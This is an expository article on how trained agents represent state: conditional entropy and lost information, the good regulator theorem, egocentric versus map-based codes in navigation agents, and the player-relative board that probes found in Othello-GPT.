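# Changed coordinates and lost information in agents' representations of state

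## Background: states, representations and the claim that capable agents need world models

In artificial intelligence and control theory, an *agent* is any system that chooses actions in an environment over time, such as a chess program or a thermostat. Most agents act on some internal record of their situation. Researchers who study trained neural networks try to recover that record from the network's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute for a given input. Sometimes the record describes the situation from the agent's own standpoint. In a well-known case, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*) found that a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black, white or empty.

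This finding may mean that the network does not represent the colours of the discs. Or the network may represent the whole board in different terms, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" back into "black". An agent that performed well without representing part of its world might count against the old claim that every sufficiently capable agent must contain a model of its world, but an agent that only used different labels would not.

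### States, histories and policies

A robot is in a square room of four cells: north-west, north-east, south-west and south-east. It can try to move one cell in any compass direction, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. The *state* of an environment is everything about it now that affects how it will respond to future actions. Here the state is the robot's cell. In Othello it is the arrangement of discs and the side to move. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives an equation for the condition that, once the current state and action are fixed, the probabilities of the next state and observation do not depend on anything earlier.

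An agent may observe less than the state. Suppose the two northern cells have a tiled floor and the two southern cells a carpet, and the robot's only sensor distinguishes tile from carpet. The robot can determine its row from a single reading, but not its column. It can learn more from the *history*, meaning the sequence of observations and actions so far. If the robot reads tile, moves west and reads tile again, it must now be in the north-west cell, wherever it began.

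A *goal* is a condition on the course of events, such as "reach the north-east cell eventually". A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. For an agent that can take on different goals, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a mapping from a history and a goal to an action.

### Representation as a function of history

Histories grow without limit, so a practical agent acts on a summary of its history, which Sinha and Mahajan call an *agent state*. The agent computes a first value Z₁ from its first observation and then updates it by a fixed rule, Z(t+1) = φ(Z(t), Y(t+1), A(t)), where Y is the new observation and A the action just taken. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a function from whole histories to values of Z, which Sinha and Mahajan call the history compression function. *Representation* and *memory* are looser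 names for the agent state. Its defining feature is that the agent's actions depend on the history only through it (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021, *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*), so information the summary omits cannot influence what the agent does.

How much the memory omits depends on its update rule. Suppose the robot keeps only its latest action and reading, a short version of the "frame stacking" common in agents that play video games. It reads tile, moves west, reads tile, moves south and reads carpet. The full history places it in the south-west cell, but the memory holds only "south, carpet", which fits both southern cells.

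A summary of the history can omit information and still be sufficient for good performance. Sinha and Mahajan give two sufficient conditions. The summary and the next action must together determine both the expected reward and the probabilities of the summary's next value, so that adding the rest of the history would change neither prediction. A summary that meets both conditions is an *information state*, and some policy that uses it alone does as well as the best policy that uses the entire history. For a robot rewarded only for standing on tile, the row alone is an information state because the row and action determine both the reward and the next row. The *belief state*, which is the probability of each possible state given the history, is always an information state. These results concern what is sufficient for good performance, whereas the claim about world models concerns what an agent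 must contain if it performs well.

### Partitions and lost information

A representation sorts the things it describes into groups. Cells that receive the same code form one group, and the set of these groups is the *partition* that the representation induces. Renaming the codes doesn't change the partition. If one robot numbers the cells 1 to 4 and another uses the same numbers in a different order, both partitions put each cell in its own group, and a fixed look-up table converts either robot's codes into the other's. A robot that records only the row has a coarser partition of two groups.

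When the agent computes its code from a history, the code, strictly speaking, partitions histories rather than states. Two routes to the same cell may then receive different codes, but this loses no information about the cell. The agent loses information about the state when one code is compatible with two different states.

The standard measure of how much goes missing is *entropy*, which comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. The entropy of the state is

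H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

the expected number of bits needed to identify it. With the robot equally likely to be in any of the four cells, H(S) is 2 bits, one for the row and one for the column. The *conditional entropy* H(S|Z) is the uncertainty about S that remains after seeing the code Z. To compute it, take the entropy of the state within each group and average over groups, weighting each by its probability. If Z is the row, every group contains two equally likely cells, so H(S|Z) is 1 bit. If Z is the number of steps to the north-east cell, the values 0 and 2 each single out one cell, while the value 1 covers two cells and occurs half the time. That leaves ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits.

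| Code | Cells that share a code | Uncertainty left, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Cell number, 1 to 4 | none | 0 |
| The same numbers, shuffled | none | 0 |
| Steps to the north-east cell | north-west and south-east | 0.5 |
| Row only | the two northern cells; the two southern cells | 1 |
| One constant symbol | all four | 2 |

H(S|Z) is zero exactly when no two states that can occur share a code. States that cannot occur don't affect this. For example, if a robot only ever stands in the north-west or south-east cell, its row alone is enough to locate it.

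Later processing cannot restore lost information. Lu and colleagues state the general rule, which is called the *data-processing inequality*. If one quantity determines another, the second cannot provide more information about the state than the first, and if each determines the other, they provide the same amount. Shuffling the cell numbers therefore loses no information, but no computation on the row alone can recover the column.

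Some uncertainty about the state would remain even if the agent kept its full history. After a single reading of tile, for example, the robot's column is unknown, and no amount of memory could determine it. The information lost by the representation is therefore H(S|Z) minus the uncertainty that remains given the full history.

In the four-cell room, anyone can read these quantities off a table. In a trained network, Z is a long list of unlabelled activations, which researchers usually examine with a *probe*. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the Othello network, describes a probe as a classifier or regressor that takes a network's activations as input and learns to predict a chosen feature. If the probe predicts accurately on new cases, the activations carry information about that feature. Failure is harder to interpret, because the information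 may be there in a form that the probe is too simple to extract. In the Othello study, linear probes for disc colour did badly, but slightly larger non-linear probes succeeded on the same network. Unlike a probe's score, conditional entropy doesn't depend on the choice of decoder, because it measures what the best possible decoder could recover.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe decodes, so both Othello studies also altered the activations and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match.

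### Two things called a world model

Li and colleagues treat the current board position as the "world" in Othello, and a world representation as an internal record of that position. Richens and colleagues use *world model* to mean a predictive model of the kind used in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward). They explicitly distinguish this from a representation of the environment's state alone, and cite the Othello work as an example of such a representation. Formally, their world model approximates the *transition function*, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, with a bound on the error of each estimated probability.

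In the four-cell room, a record of the current state is a single entry, such as "south-west". A model of the transitions is a table with sixteen rows, one for each pairing of a cell with a move, and each row lists the chances of ending up in each cell. Suppose the floor becomes slippery, so that a move succeeds nine times in ten. The possible states and a perfect record of the current cell look the same as before, but every transition that takes the robot to a new cell now has a different probability. An agent could therefore track its cell perfectly without a usable estimate of those chances, or have the whole table without knowing which cell it is in.

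The two kinds of information may also be stored in different places. Lu and colleagues divide the agent state into parts, among them a *situational* state, which summarises the agent's current circumstances, and an *epistemic* state, which holds what it has learned about the environment. In their simplified version of DQN, a well-known agent for arcade games, the situational state is the last few screen images, and the epistemic state is the network's weights and a store of past experience. A probe for the current board tests for situational information, so its success is weak evidence about epistemic information.

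State representations and world models are connected, since a transition model needs states to make predictions about. For example, the robot that records only its number of steps to the north-east cell cannot predict what happens when it tries to move east from one step away. From the north-west cell it reaches the goal, but from the south-east cell it hits the wall and stays one step away. The recorded distance and the action together do not determine the next distance, so no amount of training on recorded distances alone would make the outcome predictable. Merging two states can therefore limit what an agent can predict as well as what it can describe. It is clearer to call a record of the current state a *state representation* and to keep *world model* for information sufficient to predict what follows from actions.

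### The good regulator theorem

The first famous proof of the idea that successful agents must have models came from cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a system whose state varies at random and a regulator that responds to it. The system and regulator together determine an outcome, and Conant and Ashby called regulation successful when the entropy of that outcome is as low as possible. They wrote that their proof had moved building a model "from optional to compulsory", and concluded that the brain must therefore model its environment.

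For the proof, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which lowers its entropy. So a regulator that minimizes this entropy never mixes actions with different outcomes in the same state. It may still mix actions with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regarded such mixing as needless complexity and removed it, which makes the regulator's action a deterministic function of the system's state. They counted any such function as a model, after surveying definitions with examples ranging from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to subway maps and finding no natural boundary between models and non-models.

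That last step has drawn most of the criticism. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, describes a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and its angle is a constant function of the hole's location, but it models nothing. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, makes the same point about regulators that respond identically in every state. In terms of partitions, the theorem requires the regulator's output to group the system's states but sets no minimum number of groups, so a single group containing every state is enough.

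Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes a regulator with perfect access to the state. Such a regulator has nothing to reconstruct, and a device that merely copied its input would count as a model. The word "every" in Conant and Ashby's title is also too strong, because the result covers only regulators free of unnecessary complexity, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Conant and Ashby acknowledged this restriction in their text, but the title and the remarks about the brain became better known than the restriction. Thobani lists works in psychology, neuroscience and robotics that cite the theorem as proof that agents need internal models. Some of these works use "model" to mean a capacity to simulate possible futures, which is far more than a function from states to actions.

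In Wentworth's repair, the regulator must store information before it learns which of many tasks it will face, so its memory has to work for all of them. Recent theorems also rely on a variety of tasks. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if its *regret* (how far its success falls short of the best achievable) stays within a bound over a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals. Their proof applies to environments that the agent observes in full, and the model they recover is the transition function, which a constant response cannot supply.

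Laboratory findings about trained agents rarely take that form. Typically, a probe can read one variable from a network but not another, or two situations produce nearly the same activations. The Othello network, which represents pieces as "mine" and "yours", and the robot that records only its row both seem to lack something, but the evidence in both cases concerns the current state, while the theorem concerns how actions change it. It is therefore unclear which findings about a representation could count for or against the claim that capable agents must contain world models.

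## Invertible recodings, and why an egocentric view needs a known heading

An agent that describes a board as "mine" and "yours", or a room as "ahead" and "to the right", loses no information as long as its description, together with any other facts it holds, still determines the full state.

### Codes that keep the whole state

An *invertible recoding* is a representation in which no two states that can occur share a code, so H(S|Z) = 0. The shuffled cell numbers in the four-cell room are an example.

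Many relative descriptions meet this condition only when combined with a further fact, the *context variable* C, such as the side to move in Othello. A representation is *conditionally invertible* given C if no two states that can occur share both a code and a context, that is, if H(S|Z, C) = 0.

An agent that keeps Z but forgets C may lose information. The amount has a simple formula when states correspond one to one with pairs (Z, C), so that each state fixes its code and context, and the code and context together fix the state. Uncertainty about the state is then the same as uncertainty about the pair, and someone who already has Z is uncertain only about C:

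H(S|Z) = H(Z, C|Z) = H(C|Z).

The loss equals H(C|Z), the uncertainty about the context that remains after seeing the code. It can be smaller than H(C) because the code may contain clues to the context. If C includes facts that are not part of the state, such as the time of day in a room where nothing depends on it, H(C|Z) is only an upper limit on the loss.

### An egocentric view of a landmark

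The standard example comes from research on navigation. Wolbers and Wiener (2014), in *Challenges for identifying the neural mechanisms that support spatial navigation*, define an *egocentric* frame as one whose origin is the observer and whose axes follow the observer's heading. An *allocentric* frame is independent of the observer's position and orientation, like the grid on a map. When the observer turns on the spot, an object's egocentric direction changes but its distance does not. Walking usually changes both, but neither movement changes the object's place on the map.

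Suppose an agent stands at (2,3) on a map where the first coordinate is the number of steps east and the second is the number of steps north. The agent faces north, and a landmark stands at (5,7). The landmark is 3 steps east and 4 steps north of the agent, so the landmark's egocentric code is "4 ahead, 3 to the right".

For the general formula, let the agent's position be (pₓ, p_y), its heading θ (measured clockwise from north) and the landmark's position (x, y). The first step is a translation, which subtracts the agent's position to give Δx = x − pₓ and Δy = y − p_y. The second is a rotation:

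ahead = Δx sin θ + Δy cos θ
right = Δx cos θ − Δy sin θ

The inverse rotates back and then adds the position:

x = pₓ + ahead · sin θ + right · cos θ
y = p_y + ahead · cos θ − right · sin θ

With θ = 0, the sine is 0 and the cosine is 1, so the result is (2 + 3, 3 + 4) = (5, 7). If the heading is hidden but the agent's position is still known, the same code fits four different places.

| Heading | Where a landmark 4 ahead and 3 to the right must be |
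|---|---|
| North | (5,7) |
| East | (6,0) |
| South | (−1,−1) |
| West | (−2,6) |

If the four headings are equally likely given the view, the loss H(C|Z) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. An agent that faces north 97% of the time, and each other way 1% of the time, loses only about 0.24 bits. If the map is a room whose coordinates run from 0 to 9, a southward or westward heading would put the landmark outside the walls, so only two headings are possible and the loss is at most 1 bit.

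An agent without a compass can work out its heading if it remembers its starting direction and its turns. For example, if it started facing north and has turned left once, it faces west. *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability* reports that agents with recurrent memory, which carries information from step to step, learned egocentric and allocentric tasks in environments with limited visibility, but purely feedforward agents did not.

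One influential account of the rodent brain follows the inverse formula almost step by step. According to *Thinking of Oneself as Someone*, Touretzky and Redish proposed that the brain first combines an object's egocentric bearing with the animal's heading to get the object's bearing on the map. This code is a hybrid because the distance is still measured from the animal. Another system then adds the animal's own position, which it tracks from self-motion, and the code becomes fully allocentric.

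### Displacement to a goal

An agent may instead record its position relative to its goal. With the agent at (2,3) and the goal at (5,7), the displacement is (3,4), and subtracting it from the goal's location gives back (2,3). The context variable C is the goal's location. If the goal never moves, H(C) is zero, and the displacement alone is an invertible recoding of the position. If the goal moves between episodes, and 16 goal locations remain equally likely given the displacement, an agent that forgets the goal's location loses 4 bits of information about its position. An agent can recover its position from the displacement if it receives the goal as map coordinates, but not if it receives only "three east, four north".

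Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2026), in *A deep reinforcement learning account of competition and integration*, gave a simulated agent a code of this kind, made up of the distance to the goal, the direction of the goal measured from a fixed reference direction, and the agent's heading measured from the same reference. Since the goal stays in one place, these three numbers determine the agent's position and heading. The position could still be recovered without the heading, because the direction to the goal does not depend on which way the agent faces.

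### The same dynamics in new codes

A world model must also predict what follows from actions, and an invertible recoding preserves those predictions. The standard tool for comparing two descriptions of an environment is the *MDP homomorphism*, which Ravindran and Barto proposed in 2001. An MDP, or Markov decision process, specifies an environment's states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In the definition that *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) gives, a homomorphism consists of a state map f, which sends each state to its code, and an action map g_s for each state s, which translates the actions. When f and every g_s are one-to-one, the homomorphism is an isomorphism, as *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) notes. The rewards then match, and the transition probabilities satisfy

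P̄(f(s′) | f(s), g_s(a)) = P(s′ | s, a),

where P̄ belongs to the recoded environment. Only the labels in the transition table change, so a table that is accurate in one set of labels is equally accurate in the other. Policies keep their value too, as *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) explains.

The action map has to depend on the state because "north" requires different movements at different headings. Shani and Dayan (2026), in *Composing egocentric and allocentric maps for flexible navigation*, define a one-to-one map for each heading from the four compass directions to four egocentric actions: go forward, turn clockwise, turn anticlockwise and turn around. For an agent facing east, "north" becomes "turn anticlockwise". This turns the agent without moving it, so it must choose "north" again, which now becomes "go forward". In an environment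 where "north" moves the agent at once, whatever its heading, one action corresponds to up to two egocentric ones. The two descriptions then match over whole manoeuvres but not step by step. Shani and Dayan count only the forward moves when they compare agents, so that turning carries no penalty.

The egocentric code has its own simple dynamics. A forward step changes (ahead, right) to (ahead − 1, right), and a left turn changes it to (−right, ahead). A landmark at (4,3) moves to (3,3) after a forward step, or to (−3,4), which is 3 behind and 4 to the right, after a left turn. If forward steps fail one time in ten, the code becomes (3,3) with probability 0.9 and stays at (4,3) with probability 0.1. On the map, the agent reaches (2,4) or stays at (2,3) with the same probabilities.

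Neither update rule depends on the heading. On an open floor, the current egocentric view predicts the next one even though it does not determine the state, so a code whose current value predicts its next value well is not necessarily invertible. The definition of a homomorphism accordingly allows f to merge states. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses homomorphisms to group states that a symmetry of the environment makes equivalent.

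Such merging works only while the symmetry holds. Suppose the agent sees a landmark on its right, and a wind pushes it east after every step. The agent drifts towards the landmark if it is facing north and away from it if it is facing south, so the view alone no longer predicts what comes next. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general effect, in which an agent that receives only merged codes faces a partially observable problem even if the original environment was fully observable.

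### "Change of basis" and linear probes

Researchers often call this kind of recoding a "change of basis". In linear algebra, a change of basis multiplies a list of coordinates by a fixed invertible matrix. The rotation above fits that description for any fixed heading. Subtracting the agent's position makes the map *affine*, meaning linear apart from a constant shift. Once the heading varies, the formula multiplies the landmark's coordinates by the sine and cosine of the heading, so the map is no longer linear or affine.

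This affects what a linear probe can recover. Suppose landmarks lie equally often on every side of the agent, whichever way it faces, and all four headings are equally common. A linear probe that receives the egocentric code and the heading as separate inputs can then predict how far east a landmark lies no better than by always guessing zero, because the correct rule for each heading is the negative of the rule for the opposite heading, and the two cancel. The inputs together still determine the answer exactly, and a probe that could multiply them would recover it.

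A network can remove the difficulty by using units that respond to combinations of heading and view. *The Neuroscience of Spatial Navigation and the Relationship to Artificial Intelligence* describes a brain model by McNaughton and colleagues in which intermediate cells respond jointly to a heading and an egocentric direction. The condition H(S|Z, C) = 0 does not distinguish between these arrangements because it does not account for noise or the difficulty of decoding.

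### Whose context, and over which states

An experimenter who records a simulation always has the agent's true heading and position. If a decoder can recover a landmark's map position from the agent's activations and the recorded heading, the representation is conditionally invertible. This doesn't show that the agent could recover that position, because the agent would also need to be able to recover its heading from its memory and current input.

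*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with agents trained to reach goals in simulated houses without vision. At every step, the agent receives its position and heading relative to its starting point, and the goal's coordinates in the same frame. To estimate where the agent was some steps earlier, Wijmans and colleagues decode a displacement from its memory and add its current position, which is fair because the agent receives that position as an input.

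However, the agent never learns where in the house it started. The simulator can convert the agent's coordinates into the house's, but the agent could not do so even with a perfect record of its history, so its representation has lost no information here.

A code may also be invertible on the states that occur in training but not on others. An agent that always faced north in training can omit its heading without losing information, since "4 ahead, 3 to the right" always meant 4 north and 3 east. If the agent later turns east, the same code can also mean 4 east and 3 south.

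Wijmans and colleagues found a behavioural counterpart when they trained agents in a single house using its fixed coordinates. In that house, a pair of coordinates also determines where the nearby walls are. The agents learned the shortest paths and succeeded in every training episode, but had a 0% success rate in a new house, where the same coordinates go with different walls. Success rates don't measure decodability, so this is an analogy rather than a direct test of invertibility.

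### Egocentric and map-like codes in trained agents

The frame a trained agent uses depends on both its task and its available actions. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022), in *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*, trained networks to navigate a square arena from camera images. The goal was either a fixed, unmarked spot or, in a second task, a red cylinder that moved every ten trials. Some agents moved in compass directions, and others turned and stepped forward.

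Vijayabaskaran and Cheng then classified the 50 units in the layer before the output. They called a unit place-like if it responded in the same part of the arena whichever way the agent faced. Place-like units appeared mainly when agents with compass actions sought the fixed goal. Units tuned to the cylinder's distance and direction from the agent appeared mainly when agents with egocentric actions sought the cylinder.

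Agents with egocentric actions also learned to find the fixed goal, at a similar speed and with slightly lower final performance, but they had no place-like units. This doesn't show that they had lost information about their position. Units sensitive to heading or to particular views appeared in every combination of task and actions, and a group of such units can determine position even if no single unit does. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng sorted units one at a time and did not decode position and heading from the whole layer.

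Two codes can carry the same information and still differ in how well an agent learns from them, and the choice of frame did affect generalization. When agents had to reach the fixed goal from starting points they had not seen in training, those with egocentric actions did worse, and their performance fell further as the arena grew.

The blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues provide better evidence about position and heading. They reached 95.1% of goals in houses they had never entered. A decoder used the agents' memories to predict which nearby floor was free, and its predictions overlapped the true plan by 32.5% on average, against 12.5% for memories from an untrained network. It could also estimate where the agent had been 100 steps earlier to within about 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a chance baseline. The agents receive their current position and heading as inputs, so these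 results concern their past positions and their surroundings.

In a further experiment, Wijmans and colleagues gave an agent's final memory to a second agent and blanked the second agent's position and heading inputs. Using only the inherited memory and its own previous actions, the second agent often completed trips of up to 5 metres. This suggests that it kept track of its position and heading over short distances, although its training included an extra reward for turning towards the shortest path. The evidence for maps was mixed for agents with a depth camera. An untrained network's memory gave a better overlap score than the trained memory, but the trained memory did better on a measure that weights free and blocked floor equally.

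Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, reached a stronger conclusion about frames. Their agents foraged in 96-by-96-cell arenas and saw only a 9-by-11 window. Linear decoders recovered the agent's position relative to its starting point up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future, while egocentric position stayed at chance. The researchers interpreted this as a preference for origin-relative coding.

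The failure of a linear decoder is weak evidence that egocentric information was absent, for the reason given above. Decoding succeeded where it did because the agents were also trained to output their own position, and without that training objective it fell to chance. All the arenas also shared one orientation, so compass directions stayed constant and one decoder could work in every arena. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report no separate decoding of heading.

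Results for displacement to a goal are similarly hard to interpret. *LCLA* (2026) compares two internal codes for a wheeled robot, one computed with privileged information about the scene and one predicted without it. Linear probes recovered the goal's relative coordinates from the privileged code with an R² of 1.000 (0 is no better than guessing the average), but R² was near zero for the predicted code. Yet when the same action module received each code, the steering directions agreed 84.3% of the time. The predicted code may hold the displacement in a non-linear form, or it may keep only what steering requires and lose the rest.

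*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe recovered map coordinates, with an R² of about 0.93, from a language model trained on exploratory walks through a grid. A model trained on shortest paths represented places on opposite sides of the grid's central axis almost identically. If nothing else in its activations separated the two sides, the model would lose up to 1 bit of information about position. However, the analysis shows only the directions in which activations vary most, so a small difference between the sides could remain.

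*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) finds a coarser map that includes the approximate positions of the agent and goal but little detail about walls. Linear probes reconstructed the map with only 39.1% accuracy, and non-linear probes did better.

Probe accuracy also depends on when the activations are measured. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe identified the agent's exact cell, out of 39, in 34.8% of cases before the model reasoned about its move, and the probe's top prediction was at most one step away in 95.5%. After the reasoning, these figures fell to 13.1% and 60.8%. The agent's cell had not changed, so either the later activations hold less information about it or they hold it in a form that the probe could not read.

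## The player-relative board in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on Othello moves, is the standard example of a relative code that researchers first mistook for a non-linear record of black and white discs.

### A network that receives only moves

Othello starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares of an 8-by-8 board, and Black moves first. A player places a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The enclosed discs then change colour. A player with no such move must pass, and the game ends when neither player can move.

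Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It has 8 layers, each producing 512 numbers for every move so far. Its input is a list of squares, such as "C5", with 60 possible entries because nobody can play on the four central squares. The list doesn't include the board, the rules or the players' colours. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games. The first version's top prediction for the next move was illegal in 0.01% of test positions, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorized games cannot explain this result, because the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of the game tree, from the training data.

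They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares in every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% of squares in the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong on 26.2% of squares for an untrained network, so although a flexible probe might in principle work out the board from the moves alone, the trained network must have done most of that computation.

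To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each wrongly included or omitted move as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could reach. This showed that the network contained and used the information, but Li and colleagues described the representation as "nonlinear in an essential way".

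### The same activations with new labels

Nanda and colleagues took the same trained network and replaced the labels black and white with "mine" and "yours". A linear probe now reached 99.6% accuracy.

Two later studies checked the result. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello network, while Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, used the original one. Garg trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square, which probably explains the probes' lower scores.

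| Probe and labels | Nanda and colleagues | Hazineh and colleagues | Garg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear; black, white, empty | 75.0% | 75.8% | 74.5% |
| Non-linear; black, white, empty | 98.7% | – | 89.2% |
| Linear; mine, yours, empty | 99.6% | 99.5% | 98.6% |

*Accuracy in the best layer.*

The new labels also made the network easier to edit. Li and colleagues had needed repeated optimization steps to change a disc's colour, but Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) obtained near-zero errors even when they changed several squares at once. They also trained a probe that uses one shared code for the contents of all 64 squares. This code needed only two dimensions,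 one separating empty from occupied squares and the other separating the mover's discs from the opponent's.

The network does not seem to keep a second linear copy of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a test in which researchers removed from the activations the directions that a relative probe used for each square, then trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three labels. The test does not rule out a non-linear copy.

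A network doesn't always use a board that can be read from its activations. Hazineh and colleagues found that a single-layer network also encoded the relative board linearly, but editing that encoding did not change its predictions in the expected way. In the full-sized network, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often emerged in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board still worked in this part of the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112, so the network may combine the board with simpler rules when the board is nearly full.

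### Why black and white defeat a linear probe

A disc's colour depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is Black or White. Let r be +1 if the disc belongs to that player ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent ("yours"). Let s be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. With +1 for black and −1 for white, the disc's colour is r × s.

| Side to move (s) | Relative label (r) | Colour (r × s) |
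|---|---|---|
| Black (+1) | mine (+1) | black (+1) |
| Black (+1) | yours (−1) | white (−1) |
| White (−1) | mine (+1) | white (−1) |
| White (−1) | yours (−1) | black (+1) |

This pattern is an *exclusive-or*. A disc is white when either White is to move or the disc is "yours" (the opponent's), but not both.

A linear probe given only r and s computes a score a·r + b·s + k and predicts "black" when the score is positive. To get the first and last rows right, a + b + k and −a − b + k must both be positive. Their sum is 2k, so k must be positive. To get the middle rows right, −a + b + k and a − b + k must both be negative. Their sum is also 2k, so k must be negative. No choice of weights can therefore get all four rows right.

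The best line still classifies three of the four rows correctly, but ordinary training doesn't find it. Probes usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, a penalty for assigning low probability to the correct label. If the four rows are equally common, the penalty is lowest when a, b and k are all zero, which gives every disc a 50% chance of being black.

This accounts for the 75% accuracy in the table. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data are empty. A linear probe can identify them because a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when it appears in the list of moves. A probe that identified every empty square and chose the colour of every disc at random would be right on 53% of squares plus half of the remaining 47%, or about 76%.

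A probe with a hidden layer can compute the colour as |r + s| − 1, which equals +1 when r and s agree and −1 when they differ. Two units can compute |r + s|, one outputting r + s when it is positive and the other outputting −r − s when that is positive. The non-linear probes of Li and colleagues contained units of this type, so they could have combined a linear relative board with a linear signal for the turn.

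The difficulty also disappears if the probe is trained only on positions where the same player is to move. When Black is always to move, "mine" and "black" are the same label. Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* reports that Nanda first demonstrated the linear code by training probes on alternate moves.

The relative frame suits the network's input, which is a list of moves without colours. "Black" can therefore only mean "the player who moved first". Hazineh and colleagues describe White as moving first, while Li and colleagues have Black move first, but this difference does not affect the probe results.

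The network can also sort moves by player without computing who started. As long as nobody passes, the latest move is the opponent's, the one before it belongs to the player about to move, and so on. Attention heads pass information from earlier moves to the current one, and Nanda and colleagues found some that follow this alternating pattern. In layers 3 and 4 of Hazineh and colleagues' network, nearly every head attended either to the opponent's moves or to those of the player about to move.

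### At most one bit

Suppose that an agent kept only the relative board. It might seem to have lost the colour of every disc, perhaps dozens of bits of information, but all the colours depend on the same context variable, the side to move. States correspond one to one with pairs of a relative board Z and a side to move C, so the formula for conditionally invertible codes applies:

H(S|Z) = H(C|Z) ≤ 1 bit.

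Even this bit is usually recoverable from the board. The game starts with four discs and every move adds one, so if nobody has passed, Black moves when the number of discs is even and White moves when it is odd. The relative board gives the number of discs, so without passes H(C|Z) is zero and the relative board alone is an invertible recoding of the full state.

For example, Black's first move flips one white disc, which leaves four black discs and one white. In the relative frame, the board has one "mine" and four "yours". The total of five discs is odd, so White is to move, which means that "mine" is white and "yours" is black.

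An absolute board is also incomplete without the current player, because the grid alone may not determine what can happen next. In the starting position that Li and colleagues use, Black can open at C5, D6, E3 or F4. If White had the move on the same board, the legal squares would be C4, D3, E6 and F5. Here too, counting the discs shows whose turn it is, provided that nobody has passed. *Source code for othello*, a program for university teaching, stores the current player with the grid so that functions that receive only the state can determine whose turn it is.

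The relative frame has an advantage for Othello-GPT's task because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the mover's and which are the opponent's. The relative board alone therefore determines the legal moves, while the absolute board does so only together with the side to move. The network could lose the remaining bit of the state, which colour is to move, and still predict legal moves perfectly.

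One of Baldwin's experiments fits this account. After a middle layer, Baldwin replaced all 512 activations for the latest move with numbers calculated backwards from the relative probe to describe the board of a different game. This may have erased everything the probe did not capture, including any signal for whose turn it was. The network still gave clearly higher probabilities to the moves that were legal on the new board, although the result was not perfect. Later layers could still get information about the original game from the earlier moves, so the relative board may not have produced this result alone.

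### When a player has to pass

The disc-counting rule fails after a pass. If White has no legal move, Black places two discs in a row. From the second of those discs on, Black moves when the number of discs on the board is odd, until another pass restores the original pattern.

A relative board is then ambiguous if it can arise both with Black to move and, with the colours swapped, with White to move. Both positions have the same number of discs, so one must follow an even number of passes and the other an odd number. If q is the share of positions that follow an odd number of passes, the average loss is at most the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. For example, if q were 2%, the average loss would be at most about 0.14 bits.

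Li and colleagues' 60-entry list has no symbol for a pass, and Garg notes that the input does not mark one. The full history still determines whose turn it is, because replaying the moves under the rules shows when a player had no legal move. If the activations left the turn uncertain, the representation would have lost that information.

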